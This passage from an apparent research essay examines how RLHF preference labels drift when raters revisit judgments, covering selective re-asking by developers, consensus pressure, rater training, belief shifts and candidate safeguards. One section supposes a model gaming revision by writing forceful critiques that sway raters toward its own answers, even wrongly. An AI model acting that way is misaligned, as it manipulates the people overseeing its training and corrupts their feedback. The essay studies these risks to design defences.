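According to documents that Cox obtained, reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work are told to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They are also told not to explain their suspicions, since that would help people hide AI use. The warning signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these signs are useless if a second look consists of one click. Speed is a poor guide because an honest rater who remembers the letters can confirm a label in seconds. Asking for a written reason would give reviewers more evidence, but it brings back the risk that raters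 will favour whatever is easiest to explain.

### Asking until the answer suits

Developers can influence labels without telling raters what to choose, by deciding when to reopen a comparison. Suppose a developer hopes that raters will prefer a confident letter to a cautious one, and a rater prefers the cautious letter but picks the confident one 20% of the time. If the developer reopens the comparison after each cautious choice and stops at the first confident one, it has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting the label it wants within three looks. The final label is recorded as the rater's own, and the rater has answered honestly each time.

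A developer could do this without meaning to, simply by rechecking labels that conflict with the reward model.

Contractors may also want to deliver ratings that match. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposts a Guardian investigation into people who rate Google's AI for GlobalLogic. One worker said raters who disagreed had to attend consensus meetings, where in practice the more domineering one "bullied the other into changing their answers". Another said her time limit per task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, although each response could run to 500 words or more.

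These are individual workers' accounts, and Google told the Guardian that such ratings help measure its systems but don't directly affect its models. Still, a meeting like this could turn a disagreement between two raters into matching labels without either rater learning anything about the answers. A developer who saw only the final labels would take the match as a sign of quality. Casilli, a sociologist quoted in the article, warns that people with more cultural capital or motivation can sway such groups.

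### Training raters to fit a formula

Developers can also change how raters judge before the raters take a second look. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this openly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, to bring people's choices closer to the assumptions about those choices behind a training method.

Participants compared short stretches of driving in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost one point for every move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. A common assumption is that people prefer the stretch that earned more points. An alternative is that they prefer the stretch with better decisions, measured by how far it fell short of perfect play. These criteria can conflict when one vehicle has earned more points but driven away from its destination.

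In the first experiment, which analysed data from 124 people, some participants saw the points earned in each stretch of play and others saw how far it fell short of perfect play. Nobody told them to use these figures, but their choices fitted the corresponding assumption better than a control group's did. In the second, learning to calculate one of the measures and practising with feedback also made participants' choices fit better. The third changed only the wording of the question, and this had reliable effects in some settings but not others.

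Better conformity did not always produce better training data. Software more often learned to play nearly perfectly from the choices of people taught to judge by decisions. People taught to judge by points became more predictable, but software trained on their choices did comparatively poorly. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people to an unfamiliar game, teaching them to judge by points still influenced their choices, while teaching them to judge by decisions did not. The researchers suspect that judging by decisions, the harder method, had tired people out.

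Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this as better measurement because, they say, it changes how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That is plausible for a game in which the researchers had told everyone what a coin was worth. Survey designers do something similar when they replace a vague question with a clear one, and so do developers when they tell raters what "helpful" means.

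The argument is weaker when raters bring their own values to the task. Suppose a developer teaches raters to judge letters by how firmly they state a demand, then invites them to revise their earlier labels. Many will probably switch from the polite letter to the firmer one. The developer could say the raters now apply the standard correctly, but the raters may still think the polite letter is better. In the game, the researchers could check the results against the true points, but letters have no such score. The developer therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether training revealed the raters' values or replaced them.

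An untrained control group, like the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept, would at least show how much the training had changed the labels. The developer could also ask trained raters which letter they themselves would send. If their answers differed from their labels, the labels would reflect the developer's policy more than the raters' preferences.

### Changing what raters believe about the model

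Raters' choices can also depend on how capable they think the AI is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed some people a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

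People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have made the more cautious choices. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and used only answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Nobody judged the same clips before and after a video, so the experiment shows that beliefs can shift preferences but not how often they would lead someone to revise.

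Correcting raters' beliefs about how often software errs can improve training, because the best choice depends on the error rate. A road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a car that often swerves. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with software that sometimes moved at random and simulated raters who assumed a particular rate of random moves. When the software moved at random half the time, training on the choices of raters who knew this gave an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed it never did. But when the software moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it never did produced a score of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for accurate raters.

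Dandekar and colleagues suggest periodically showing raters the current model's behaviour while collecting preferences. This would give raters a sensible reason to revise older labels when the model changes, but it would also let a developer steer them by choosing what to show. A developer who wanted a bolder chatbot could show raters ten excellent legal letters before they revisit their labels and leave out the one that cited an invented law. Picking the examples at random from the model's recent work would make this harder.

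### Persuasive text between looks

A chatbot may benefit from revision if raters read something it wrote, such as a critique of the answers, between their first and second judgments. Researchers have repeatedly found that text written by AI models can change people's opinions, and that people tend to like sycophantic answers. Most of this research is on ordinary conversations, so we can't tell from it how many labels a persuasive critique would change.

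A model can game revision without planning to. Suppose raters first reject its answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, then read a critique by the same model. They switch to its answer in 5 of those 40 after a plain critique, and in 10 after a forceful one. If training uses the revised labels to reward the critique as well as the answer, it will favour the forceful style, even if the five additional switches were all mistakes. Raters who secretly ask a chatbot for help could create the same problem, particularly if they ask the chatbot they are judging.

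A developer could have a separate model write the critique and give that model no reward for changing labels. The developer could also show raters the best case for each answer, although they might still choose the worse answer if its case were better written. To measure how much the writing still influenced raters, the developer could add accurate critiques to some comparisons with known answers and false critiques to others. If raters switched after 60% of the accurate critiques and 50% of the false ones, the writing would be affecting them much more than the facts. The random references in the painting task worked in a similar way. The developer would have to correct the false claims afterwards so that raters didn't rely on them in later judgments.

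### Which safeguards have been tested?

Researchers have used most of the obvious safeguards in experiments, but usually to measure something other than cheating.

| Safeguard | Existing evidence | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Locking the first answer | PrivacyAlign collected a judgment before showing AI help, but didn't test the alternative | That it makes raters more careful |
| Logging every change and invitation | None in these studies | That anyone would detect selective invitations |
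| Blind re-rating | Measures how much raters waver, including on AI answers | That it exposes dishonest raters |
| Placebo prompts | Tested on retirement choices | How often raters of AI answers change labels when nothing is wrong |
| Random selection of comparisons | Served as a control in the flat-price experiment | That it prevents bias in AI training |
| Pay that doesn't depend on the direction of a change | Flat pay worked for birds and paintings, but had no rival scheme to beat | That it works for AI answers |

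Locking a rater's first answer lets a developer see how it changed on the second look. Locking doesn't prevent careless first answers, though, and writing down an answer can make people slower to accept good information later. Blind re-rating hides the earlier answer, which removes the pressure to match it, but a rater whose pay depends on consistency can keep private notes.

Logs are useful only if they include the comparisons that nobody reopened. In the earlier example, reopening only the 50 labels that favoured cautious answers led to 13 switches and left 15 errors. Reopening 50 comparisons at random would have produced the same number of switches and errors on average. But the switches would have gone equally in both directions, leaving the labels split 50 to 50 instead of 63 to 37. An auditor who counted only changes or errors could not tell the two policies apart.

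Reopening labels at random is less efficient when mistakes are rare, because most of the reopened labels will be right. A developer could target likely mistakes and also reopen a small random sample for comparison. If raters moved towards the reward model's choice much more often in the targeted group, the developer would need to find out whether they were correcting errors or giving in to pressure. Check questions could settle this for factual judgments. For matters of taste, the developer could use placebo prompts to estimate the pressure to switch, but these wouldn't show whether the remaining changes were improvements.
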